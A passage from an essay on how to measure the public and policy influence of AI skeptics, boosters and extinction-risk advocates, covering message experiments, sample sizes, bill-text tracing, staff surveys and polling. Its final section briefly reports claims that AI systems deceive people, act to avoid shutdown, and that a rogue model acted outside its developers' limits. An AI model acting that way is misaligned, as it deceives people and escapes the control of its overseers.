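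Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and states that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support the conclusion that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary readers noticeably less worried about present harms. But critics also fear that extinction risk takes up money and lawmakers' time. A committee with room for one more hearing has to choose between topics, and nobody in these experiments faced a choice like that.

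In another message test, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of warning among 1,063 respondents. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI, and that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. They work for organizations with an interest in influencing the public, so an independent replication would be valuable.

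Neither experiment included the skeptics' argument. A test of all three camps would need a group that reads that AI is overrated, one that reads a booster's case, one that reads a warning of catastrophe, and a control group that reads about something unrelated. It should ask how capable AI is as well as how worrying, because a skeptic who succeeds might leave people *less* afraid. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the size is roughly:

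people per group = 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

To detect a small difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the study would need 1,600 people in each group and 6,400 in total. If researchers questioned them again a month later to see whether the effect had lasted, and 40 percent dropped out, the study would have to start with about 10,700.

### Influence on officials

A handful of senators and their staff can matter more to a bill than millions of viewers, which is the reason to weight audiences by quality, as Abramovitch did. But a weight only represents how valuable an official's attention would be. It doesn't show whether the argument led the official to do anything.

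**Tracing an argument into documents** is one way to judge whether visibility led to influence. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords report in which a committee said that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an earlier editorial in the journal Nature that made much the same argument. The resemblance suggests that the critics of extinction talk had an effect, but the committee could have got the idea from a witness or a newspaper column, or thought of it independently. The committee also said that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out, so a researcher relying on a keyword search might attribute the report to the risk advocates' influence.

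An unusual phrase, a specific numerical threshold or a copied mistake is much better evidence of influence than a shared opinion. The researcher can compare an advocate's written submission with successive drafts of a bill, using the same overlapping runs of words that identify copies of a news story. If a passage from the submission is missing from the draft before a hearing and appears in the next one, the advocate probably contributed to the change. This method has a serious bias because boosters who oppose regulation succeed when a bill fails, and a failed bill contains none of their words. The researcher should therefore also examine amendments, vetoes and bills that never reached a vote, and ask the people involved why they happened or stalled.

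**Surveying staff** can reveal influence that leaves no written record. The survey should first ask open questions, such as whose work the person consulted on the last AI bill and what it changed, and only then show a list of names. Staff may name a respected professor instead of the lobbyist whose memo they used. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. If 6 of 40 randomly chosen staff members mention a skeptic, the estimate is 15 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 7 to 29 percent.

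**Comparing places or dates** can show whether exposure made a difference:

effect = change where exposure was high − change where exposure was low

Suppose support for an AI law rises from 40 to 48 percent in counties where a campaign advertised, and from 42 to 47 percent in similar counties where it didn't. The estimated effect is 8 − 5 = 3 points, assuming support would have risen equally in both sets of counties without the advertising. But a group such as Build American AI has good reason to advertise where hostility to data centers is growing fastest. If it does, its campaign could look useless or even harmful when it had helped. Choosing the counties at random would solve this problem, but the campaign would have to agree to it.

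Countries are harder to compare. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) says that Americans are becoming more negative about AI, while trust is stable or rising in most countries outside the English-speaking world. This seems consistent with Piper and Pearman's finding that AI coverage is more cautious in North America than in China, India and the Middle East. But these places also differ in their politics and job markets, and where the public is already pessimistic about AI, journalists may be writing to suit their readers.

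Timing can mislead as easily. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread spread across X in September 2026. Navigator Research found that 42 percent of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51 percent unfavorably that month, compared with 46 and 45 percent in early October. The balance of favorable over unfavorable views thus improved by 10 points. Hardly anyone would attribute that improvement to Coxon, but many people would have attributed a 10-point fall to him on equally weak evidence. With about 1,000 people in each survey, chance alone could shift the balance by up to about 8 points. Monthly figures for a year or more before the event would show how unusual such a swing is.

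### Visibility is no evidence of being right

The three camps make incompatible claims about how powerful AI will become, so at least one of them is wrong, however much attention it gets. A false claim can also persuade people and lead to a change in the law.

Looking at what well-informed people believe does not fully solve this problem. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 71 percent of those who scored highest on a quiz about AI's current abilities wanted expert-level AI either never developed or developed only once it had been shown to be controllable and safe, compared with 45 percent of the lowest scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and take action to avoid being shut down, two facts that risk advocates often cite. Someone who had learned these facts from a risk advocate would score higher and might also be more worried, so the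 score partly measures whose material people have read.

A better method is to record each camp's dated predictions and check them, as Luu did with Zitron's. This works well for a skeptic who says a model can't do a particular task or a booster who names a year for AGI, but badly for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm them. Researchers can still check risk advocates' smaller claims. OpenAI's rogue model supports their warning that AI systems may act outside the limits their developers set, but it is weak evidence about whether such a system could kill everyone.
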